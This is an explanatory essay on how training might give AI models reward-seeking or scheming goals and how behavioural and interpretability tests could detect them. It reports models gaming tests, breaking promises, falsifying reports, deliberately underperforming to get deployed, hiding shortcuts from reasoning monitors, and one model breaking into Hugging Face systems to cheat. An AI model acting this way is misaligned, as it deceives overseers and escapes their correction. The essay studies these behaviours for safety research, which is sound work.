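Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups reward-seeking with similar motivations. A model might want a high reward for the whole episode, or a high return for each action. If training gives a single reward at the end, without discounting, every action in the episode has the same return, so these two motivations produce the same behaviour. A model might instead want its own tendencies to survive into deployment. It would usually seek reward too, but would give up some reward if a high score might alert its developers. Training away visible reward-seeking could leave this kind of model,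 which would be harder to detect.

### Which motivation would training pick?

If several motivations would lead a model to get the maximum score, something other than the score must determine which one it learns. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on whether models might scheme examines what that could be, and Mallen and Shlegeris draw on several of his arguments.

The counting argument favours scheming over reward-seeking. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to score well in training, so far more goals lead to scheming than there are kinds of reward-seeking. But this matters only if training is about equally likely to produce each goal. If there were 1,000 scheming goals for every reward-seeking one, and each scheming goal was 10,000 times less likely to arise than a reward-seeking one, reward-seeking would still be ten times more likely overall, though nobody knows the real numbers.

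Simplicity could favour both scheming and reward-seeking over a mixture of drives, because a single general goal covers situations that would otherwise need many separate drives. Speed would favour the mixture, because narrow drives need the least reasoning. A reward-seeker needs more, and a schemer needs more still because it also has to work out that a high score serves its long-term goal.

There is also an argument that schemers could turn into reward-seekers. A schemer keeps checking whether scoring well still serves its real goal. In training the answer is always yes, so the check never changes what the model does, and Redwood Research suggests that it might gradually disappear. Carlsmith, however, considers a model that has an imperfect goal partway through training. Gradient descent might turn it into whichever top-scoring model is nearest, and that could be a schemer because so many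 different goals can lead to scheming.

Mallen and Shlegeris use such arguments to adjust the odds and don't claim that any is decisive. They also doubt that training reaches the highest possible reward. Many models never happen to try tricks that would have raised their score during reinforcement learning, so they stay closer to what they learned in pretraining. Evidence from Google DeepMind fits this. Its researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to a pretrained Gemini model and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. They caution that this may not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini.

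In its basic version, the behavioural selection model also leaves out developers testing and retraining an AI, though Mallen and Shlegeris discuss how to add this. It does not cover AIs that reflect on their own goals, and Mallen has since said such reflection might be the main influence on what AIs want. It barely accounts for the order of events in training. If early penalties stop an AI from trying a certain trick, it may never learn that a subtler version would be rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model won't be much help if motivations depend heavily on this kind of history.

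Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could use such measurements to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

### Habits without a goal

A more sceptical view is that much of what looks like reward-seeking is a set of habits. Unlike a model that pursues a goal, a model acting from habit keeps using the same methods when new information shows that they don't work.

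The stock phrases of language models look like habits. When a user tells Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, that its mannerisms are annoying, the model can agree, explain why they don't please this user, and still keep using them. If it were trying to please the user, or a grader standing in for the user, it should adapt. A likely explanation is that an automatic grader scored this style highly in nearly every training context, so the model never had to learn when to use it.

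Everyday use offers some further support. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score on one of its main tests because the model cheated so much. Yet some programmers who use it daily say they hardly ever see it cheat. A model that looked for a hidden grader in every conversation would waste a lot of effort and be much less useful. Other users report frequent cheating in ordinary coding work, though, so these reports don't settle how common cheating is.

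Habits can't explain everything models do. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on a test. A fixed habit would not be enough for a task like that, which requires the model to notice that one method has failed and devise another. Researchers have also measured models changing their behaviour according to what they believe a grader wants.

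The claim that current models have no goals at all therefore seems too strong. More plausibly, they pursue a high score flexibly in situations that resemble graded tasks, and behave quite differently elsewhere, with some leftover habits. In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, this would be a mixture, with a drive towards reward that is active only in some contexts. A training reward curve would reveal little about the other contexts, because all of its data come from graded tasks.

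### Could a language model want low prediction error?

Pretraining minimises a model's prediction error. Minimising prediction error is also a fair description of how a model behaves just after pretraining, because it usually outputs something close to its best estimate of how the text would continue, given what it knows and how well it can reason. Neither statement implies that the model has low error as a goal.

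Turner distinguishes between kinds of "caring about loss". A model that aimed to make its predictions accurate might choose to write text that is easy to predict. Suppose two openings are equally common in the training data. One always leads to a prayer the model has memorised, and the other to a string of random digits, each of which adds ln 10, or 2.30 nats, to the loss. An accurate predictor gives each opening a probability of 0.5 and produces each about half the time when it generates text. A model that aimed for low error on the rest of the text would always choose the opening that leads to the prayer.

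Pretraining discourages this preference. The next token comes from a fixed text, so the model can't steer towards easier material. If it gave the prayer a probability of 0.9, its average loss on the opening would rise from 0.69 to

−(0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 0.1) = 1.20

and it would gain nothing later. Gradient descent would remove the preference unless the model showed it only when generating its own text. Since a model that did so would have exactly the same pretraining loss as one without the preference, the loss curve could not reveal it.

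The test would be whether a model sacrifices accuracy on one token to make later tokens easier to predict, and whether it finds new ways to do so when the old ones stop working. Repetitive output alone would be weak evidence, since Gopalani and Hu's small transformers also produced it early in training.

A model's objective might instead be to lower the loss value stored in the computer's memory, including by interfering with the computation that produces it. In reinforcement learning, an action that corrupted the grader could earn more reward, and training would then make that action more likely. Ordinary pretraining can't reinforce such interference, because the model's outputs can't alter how the program computes the loss.

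### A penalty that changed the words

A training signal can improve without producing the change its designers wanted. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning over the run, so by this measure the penalty seemed to be working.

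But the model did not take fewer shortcuts. Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, would have become 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80, much less than the drop in hacking-related terms suggests.

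*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a comparison from Google's report with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer used to compute the training signal. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change in wording.

A reward-seeker might learn to conceal its shortcuts, but Turner's account explains the figures equally well. On that account, the penalty made certain words less likely and left in place the computations that produced the shortcuts. The result therefore doesn't show that the model wanted to hide anything.

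## Which behavioural tests can show what a model is pursuing?

Either reward-seeking or trained habits could explain the unmentioned shortcuts in Google's training run. To tell such explanations apart, an experimenter needs a situation where they predict different behaviour. In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to distinguish an agent that pursued the coin from one that ran to the right.

A difference in behaviour may not reflect a difference in goals. An agent that misses the coin may be unable to reach it, or may not recognise it in its new place. Similarly, Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. The experimenter therefore also needs evidence that the model could have acted otherwise and could recognise the situation.

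Even creating the conflict is hard with language models. A model pursuing its user's goals and a model pursuing a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. An experimenter could write in the prompt that the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, but a capable model may not treat this as true, or may recognise the prompt as a test and do whatever it predicts the tester hopes to see.

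### Changing what a model believes

In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a method that keeps the conflict out of the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers change those beliefs by synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where some false claim is true. The researchers then fine-tune the model they want to test on these documents, and it comes to treat the claim as fact.

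The claims are about three small choices of programming style. The first is whether to build a Python list with a for-loop or with a list comprehension, which is a compact one-line form. The other two are whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors or stop when one occurs. The models can write code in either style, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain their choices. To check that the fine-tuned models had learned the preferences, the researchers asked them directly who prefers which style. The OpenAI o3 checkpoints they tested nearly always identified the grader's preference correctly, and usually the others' too.

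The documents describe only what the grader or some other authority prefers. If they described AI models writing list comprehensions, a model might start doing the same by imitation.

Giving the model a single belief was not enough to show what it was pursuing. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and writes more of them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues call this inference belief transfer, and it spoiled their first experiments. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional EU law that requires comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please different authorities all changed their style by roughly the same amount, whichever authority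 the documents described.

### The grader gap

The solution was to fine-tune two copies of the model with opposite beliefs. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The other learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions:

gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

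Some invented rates show how to read it:

| Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Gap in points | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | +40 | The model sides with the grader. |
| 20% | 75% | −55 | The model sides with users. |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | The model sides with neither. |

In the last row, the documents may have made the model write more comprehensions just by mentioning them often. That effect is the same in both copies, so it cancels out.

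A gap in percentage points looks small if the model nearly always uses one style. Højmark and colleagues therefore mostly report the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate p with ln(p/(1 − p)). The 70% and 30% in the table give a log-odds gap of 1.69. Rates of 99% and 95% differ by only 4 percentage points, but their log-odds gap is almost as large, at 1.65.

### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, taken during reinforcement learning for capabilities and before any safety training. They compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. With six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions, they needed 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. They tested each on 14 sets of coding tasks.

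On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training for each of the three authorities it was compared with. In every pairing, the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first was 1.000 (to three decimal places). Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to any authority in the documents.

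The trend was less consistent in individual tasks. It was clear on short Python problems, but on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank, with a 17% chance that it grew.

Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning, so they may only have become better at remembering those claims. To check, the researchers counted only responses whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, but this result is based on few responses. On ten of the 14 sets of tasks, at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's responses qualified.

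Another possibility is that coding tasks bring graders to mind more readily than users or executives. When the models mentioned anyone's preferences, these were almost always the grader's. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to coding, but have not done so. They found that the gap also grew in many tasks built around moral or safety conflicts rather than routine programming, which makes this explanation less likely.

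The trend did not appear when Højmark and colleagues stated the conflict in the prompt. Both the first and last checkpoints sided with the grader, but the first often had the larger gap. The gaps for the safety-trained model GPT-5.5 were even less stable. With the conflict in the user's message, its gaps against the two other authorities were +19 and +40 points, but adding one line with a task name that hinted at a "subtle bug" changed them to −9 and −5. The researchers think the most likely reason is that models reason about the purpose of such prompts, and that later checkpoints do so more. The last checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps.

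### Promises and false reports

Because quotation marks matter little, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In one test, the model can complete a programming task only with a certain editing tool. To get the access rights it needs, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then either keep its promise and fail the task, or break its promise and finish it.

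One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint can keep a promise, since it did so 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Before the fine-tuning, it broke the promise close to 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed little, and nearly all of the gap came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. Without any documents, the model already behaved much as if finishing was what counted.

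A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The model's behaviour differed little between the two beliefs at the early checkpoint but differed greatly at the late one.

These results are worrying for anyone who relies on honesty tests. A developer who saw a model keep its promises 91% of the time might conclude that it values honesty, even though the model would break most of its promises if it believed the grader wanted something else.

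### Does the method find the right authority?

Nobody knows in advance what o3 is pursuing, so Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every copy sided with the authority it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing copy, for instance, favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

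The results were less clear on three other sets of coding tasks. The copies trained to please the grader and the leadership still favoured the grader and the leadership respectively, but the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. Training shifted the copy towards users on all four sets, but not always far enough to reverse that preference. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training of this copy rather than to the method.

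That may be right, but it is also a reason to be cautious about interpreting a single gap. The documents about one authority may be more believable or memorable than those about another, which would shift the gap for any model. Comparing two models is safer when both were given the same documents, because most such biases then cancel. The rise in the gap across o3's checkpoints is therefore better evidence than its size at any one checkpoint.

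The method also passed a test on models that the researchers had not trained. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to produce two reward hackers, which learned to get past coding tests by editing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward hacker made from it. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers had separately had the impression that the Kimi model took up reward-seeking more slowly.

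The documents never mentioned editing test files. If gpt-oss-120b had learned only to edit test files, it would have no reason to respond to a grader's preference for list comprehensions, so the training seems to have taught it something more general about satisfying graders.

A gap near zero is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't use the new belief. A model can state a fact when asked directly but fail to use it during a task, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. More capable models might also recognise that the belief was implanted. The researchers scanned about 80,000 responses for signs of this and found only one in which the model questioned whether the information was a trick, though a model could have such doubts without writing them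 down.

### Approval for its own sake or as a means

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval as an end in itself or only as a means to another goal. Mallen and Shlegeris's reward-seekers are of the first kind, and their schemers are of the second. The grader gap cannot distinguish the two, because both will write comprehensions if they believe that the grader likes comprehensions.

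To separate the goal of scoring highly from another goal, an experimenter would need a case in which a high score harms the other goal. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 study by OpenAI, includes an evaluation that comes close. The model has to answer a set of questions, and learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above a certain threshold. A model that wants the highest score should answer as well as it can, while one that wants to be deployed should get some answers wrong on purpose.

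The o3 checkpoint from the end of capabilities training underperformed in 1.7% of samples, and the released o3 did so in 10.8%. OpenAI's researchers think concern about deployment or losing capabilities was at least part of the reason. But a reward-seeker could also underperform if it concluded that the real, hidden grader rewarded low scores. The late o3 checkpoint's reasoning contained so much speculation about each test's purpose that its behaviour could fit almost any interpretation.

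### What models write about their graders

Sometimes a model states in its written reasoning that it is trying to satisfy a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the Apollo and OpenAI study, gives an example from a late o3 checkpoint. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

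Researchers have explored similar toy environments in more detail. The prompt gives an instruction, and a hint suggests that a different answer will earn the reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released model, whether the hint used the word "reward" or a similar term such as "score" or "grade". It even decoded hints written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously difficult to reason in.

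To test whether the model had misunderstood which instruction counted, the researchers stated in the prompt that following the hint would be misaligned. The late checkpoint followed it less often, but still sometimes did. The same happened when the prompt warned that people would review the reasoning of any model that used the hint. In some cases, the model decided the warning was a bluff.

OpenAI's study looks at this kind of reasoning more broadly. In the study, *metagaming* means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, as when a player in a tabletop role-playing game uses knowledge their character wouldn't have. During o3's capabilities training, metagaming increased in tests of both alignment and ability. The share of samples containing one narrow form of it, remarks that a task looks like an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests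 but stayed at zero on ability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase in metagaming, because in one environment it rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

It is tempting to read an objective straight off such text, but there are several obstacles:

- **The words change their meaning.** As training went on, the model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it. It used "Redwood", apparently from Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. A search for the word "grader" would miss much of this.
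- **The link to action is weak.** In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its answers to a survey, it reasoned more and more about oversight, but by the end of training it lied about as often as at the start.
- **A model can think about a grader without obeying it.** It may consider what the grader wants and then act on other values.
- **The reasoning may go unwritten.** In the environment where models can falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing its reasons down.

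Someone reading only the models' written reasoning would also have missed the trend that the grader gap revealed. Højmark and colleagues found that, on tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints both discussed graders in 30% to 32% of responses.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The tests so far start with candidate objectives, such as pleasing the grader or the user. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal or nearly optimal. There are always many such functions. For example, if every action earned zero reward, any behaviour would be optimal.

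With language models, the calculation can be surprisingly simple. Reinforcement learning often maximises a reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the probabilities the model had before this training. If β sets the strength of the penalty and p₀ is the starting probability of a response y to a prompt x, the ideal result of training is

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Comparing two responses a and b to the same prompt removes Z(x):

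r(a) − r(b) = β × [ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) − ln(p(b)/p₀(b))]

Suppose both responses had a probability of 0.5 before training, and they now have 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the inferred difference in reward is 0.1 × (ln 1.6 − ln 0.4), or about 0.14.

This calculation gives a reward that fits for any two versions of a model that give every response some probability, even if they differ only by random damage to the weights. Finding such a reward is therefore no evidence that the model pursues it. As with the behavioural objective of Hubinger and colleagues' brick, the fit means little unless the reward is simple and predicts what the model does on new prompts.

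The calculation also can't show whether the model "prefers" one prompt to another, because adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change the probabilities. A more serious problem is that different rewards can fit the behaviour equally well, as a reward for reaching doors and a reward for reaching red things do in the mazes with red doors.

Inverse reinforcement learning also requires an assumption about how skilled the model is. If a model gets 40% of difficult questions wrong, it may be optimising for correct answers but lack the knowledge to give them, or it may have the knowledge and be deliberately answering wrongly. The same answers lead to opposite conclusions about its objective, depending on the assumption.

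### Reading objectives from a series of checkpoints

Another way to find candidates is to look at how a model's answers change during training. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, automate this with a method called Obj-Disco. Developers often train language models on scores from a reward model, which is a separate network that rates responses, and it can be unclear what those scores favour. Obj-Disco tries to explain them as a weighted sum of a few objectives described in plain English, such as "increase response length and verbosity". It builds the list one objective at a time:

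1. It finds prompts where the objectives already on the list explain the scores badly.
2. It gives a language model the responses to these prompts from successive checkpoints, and asks it to describe the main change.
3. Other language models rate responses on each proposed objective, and the method picks the one that most improves the fit to the scores.
4. It keeps this objective only if different judges rate it similarly and its average rating follows a regular trend over training.

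To validate the method, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin trained new models on the discovered objectives alone and scored them with the original reward. In every setting, including some where they had built the reward from three known objectives, the new models reached more than 90% of the score of a model trained on the original reward. This percentage slightly overstates the result because it doesn't subtract the score a model has before training. If a model started at 0.6 and reached 0.8 with the original training but 0.72 with the new training, the percentage would be 90%, although the new training produced only 60% of the gain.

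Participants saw a modest resemblance between the Obj-Disco model and the original trained model. When they chose which of four responses was most like one from the original, they picked the Obj-Disco model's response 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the next best method and 25% by chance.

The method was more impressive at finding something unexpected. The researchers trained a model with a publicly available reward model for helpfulness and ran Obj-Disco on it 34 times. In 58.8% of the runs, Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective, such as becoming more willing to discuss illegal or unethical acts. Asking a language model to list the objectives in one go never found one. Intermediate checkpoints seemed to help. In a small comparison, Obj-Disco found important misaligned behaviour in three of four trials with all the checkpoints, but in one of four with just the first and last.

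Obj-Disco needs the reward scores as well as the outputs, so it mainly explains the training signal. If the reward favours long answers and the answers get longer, the model may be pursuing length itself, pursuing a high score, or following a learned habit. All three would produce the same series of responses. The method is better suited to suggesting hypotheses. For example, once it has found that training favours long answers, an experimenter could use paired documents to test whether the model still writes long answers when it believes the grader prefers short ones.

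### A curve for the disposition itself

Repeating such a test at several checkpoints shows how the disposition changes during training, which a loss or reward curve doesn't show. Two models could have identical reward curves while the gap between grader and developer rises in one and stays flat in the other. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in this gap could be a warning sign that the grader is rewarding something the developers didn't intend.

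The o3 study measured the gap at only four checkpoints from a single training run, and even that took 144 fine-tuned models for the style choices alone. These measurements show that the gap grew, but not whether it grew steadily or jumped between two checkpoints. For the broken promises, the study has only two checkpoints, with a gap of 16 points early in training and 78 late. It also doesn't compare the gap with the run's reward curve, so we don't know whether the model's reward was rising quickly, slowly or not at all while its honesty came to depend on the grader.

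## Which interpretability tests could support a claim about a learned objective?

The grader gap shows whose preferences a model's behaviour follows, but not whether the model contains a goal that its computation uses. To support a claim that it does, researchers have to look inside the network. Methods for doing this have given fairly clear results on small game-playing agents and more doubtful ones on language models.

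### What the evidence has to show

Suppose someone claims that a network steering a mouse through mazes represents the goal of reaching the cheese. If so, the cheese's position should be decodable from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A linear probe, the simple classifier that Naidu and colleagues used to find quiet features, might decode it. But the network receives a picture of the maze, so a probe could find the cheese's position even if the mouse ignored the cheese. Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

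Changing the decoded position should also change where the mouse goes. Ablation is a weak test of this, because a mouse that stops reaching the cheese may have lost either its goal or its ability to navigate. Editing the activations to represent a different square is more informative. If the mouse then reaches that square, the edit has changed its destination without removing its ability to navigate.

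The edit should also work in new situations. In mazes where every door is red, an edit that moves "the door" and one that moves "the red thing" would have the same effect. Only a maze with a blue door could show which of the two the network represents.

Even a successful edit may fit more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks so small that researchers can list every candidate explanation of how they compute simple logical functions. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and several algorithms matched its internal states when the researchers intervened on those states.

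### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made the most direct attempt to find a goal in a network, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five region at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes parted. They conclude that the agent has at least two goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

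A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that works like a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these maps and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was.

To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, by encoding the cheese's position.

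Next, Mini and colleagues set a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, which shows that it could still navigate. But they could not send it anywhere they chose, as the edit worked less well for places far from the agent's usual route to the top-right corner.

They measured success by the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the target, averaged so that long and short paths are comparable. In small mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-move path, a probability of 0.647 per move gives a 1.3% chance of reaching the target without a detour, and 0.695 gives 2.6%, though an agent that takes a detour can still arrive. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network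 must also track the cheese.

Mini and colleagues also used activation steering, which means adding a vector to a network's activations while it runs. They made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner had an effect only when they added it. If the vectors simply controlled the strength of two goals, adding or subtracting either one should have changed the agent's behaviour.

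These experiments come close to meeting all the conditions for a represented objective, but the edits may have changed where the network registers the cheese as being, rather than what it pursues. Subtracting the cheese vector, for example, often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. An agent with a fixed tendency to approach cheese would respond to the edits the same way. The results are good evidence that the network uses an internal record of the cheese's position to choose its moves, but weaker evidence that it has a separate goal that someone could change from cheese to, say, a yellow gem.

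### Networks that plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned to play without being given a model of the game to plan with.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes used only the network's 32 activations for that square, but they did far better than similar probes that received the board itself. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves before starting, the predictions improved during the wait, which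 suggests that the network was refining a plan.

They then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the player normally takes the short one. Using the vectors that the probes had learned, they edited the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the player, or a box, towards the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the player solved the level by the long route. The success rates were:

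| Edited layer | Player's route | Same edit with random vectors | Box's route | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The player still had to solve the level, so these results show that the edits redirected it without destroying its skill. But the levels were simple, and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that on hard levels a more precise edit was needed to affect the player's actions. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later showed how to read the plans from the network's channels without probes.

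These results are strong evidence that the network plans, but they don't show that it represents an objective, because the edits changed the route while the boxes still ended up on the targets. To test for a represented objective, a researcher would have to change what the network is planning for, perhaps by making it push the boxes to different squares, and check that it still plans well. The learned value function in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* may be closer to an objective, if the network uses it to choose between plans.

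### Optimisation within a prompt

Von Oswald and colleagues found something inside a transformer that looks even more like an optimiser. They studied in-context linear regression, the same task that Hoogland and colleagues gave their second model, which had to infer a hidden linear rule from the examples in its prompt. They showed that a simplified attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent on those examples, and that small trained transformers make nearly the same predictions as this method.

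Suppose the rule is y = w·x, and we want the w that minimises the squared error on the examples:

inner loss = ½ Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

A simplified attention layer can compute this sum exactly. It compares the new input with each example input, multiplies each example output by the result, and adds the products.

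For example, if the hidden rule is y = 2x and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the first step with η = 0.1 gives w = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3. A second step, which another layer could perform, gives w = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6. The network's own weights don't change during either step.

Such a network may not be a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because their definition requires an explicitly represented objective. The layer computes one fixed formula, which is a gradient step for squared error, but it contains no description of squared error that someone could replace with another loss. To minimise absolute error instead, the layer would need different weights, because the first step would have to be η Σ sign(yᵢ) xᵢ, which gives w = 0.3 in the example. But it is unclear how much of a circuit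 someone can change before it counts as a new circuit rather than the same optimiser with a new objective.

An inner regression loss is very different from a goal about the world, because it measures only how well a rule fits the numbers in the prompt. A network can minimise it without evaluating the effects of its answer or tending to seek prompts that are easier to fit. The result does weaken one argument against mesa-optimisation, which is that training would never favour building an optimiser inside a network.

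### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

It is much harder to know which goal to look for in a language model. Marks and colleagues (2025) therefore built a model organism with a known objective and asked four teams of people to investigate it. The model exploited flaws in reward models and hid that it was doing so. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues note in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) that teams identified the objective partly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a few features from a long learned list. Auditors can look at which text activates each feature.

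Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made a public version from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They followed the original's three stages of training:

1. The model learned from synthetic documents that reward models have 52 biases, such as a liking for film recommendations.
2. It was rewarded for exploiting most of these biases. Marks and colleagues used imitation and reinforcement learning here. The replication used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.
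3. It learned to keep its objective hidden when an automated interviewer tried to make it confess.

Sheshadri and colleagues left five biases out of the second stage, so the model had read about them in the documents but had never practised exploiting them. It still exploited them more often after that stage, so it had probably learned something more general than a list of separate habits.

The third stage reduced confessions to nearly zero, but the model still exploited the biases as often as before. Marks and colleagues had got some information from their model by having it write the user's side of a conversation (1.2% of samples) or continue a text about the assistant's strange behaviour (11.4%), but neither approach worked on the replication. Someone relying on what the model said about itself might have concluded that the third stage had removed the objective.

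Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder. One feature was active both when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding unnecessary decimal places, and when it processed the documents about the biases. This suggests the model had connected the separate behaviours. But in the original Llama, the same feature mainly responds to technical text, including chemistry. Sheshadri and colleagues are also unsure whether finding the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

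A researcher could test whether the model uses the feature by suppressing the feature and checking whether the model stops exploiting the biases, including the five it was never trained to exploit, while its answers remain otherwise good.

### Are model organisms realistic?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 model organisms with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. But a method that finds an implanted trait may not find one that develops by itself.

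Szablewski and colleagues show how much the result of an interpretability test can depend on how the model acquired the trait. They trained 61 model organisms with three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and tuned them so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. Any large difference in how easily a tool found the trait should therefore come from something other than how often the models showed it.

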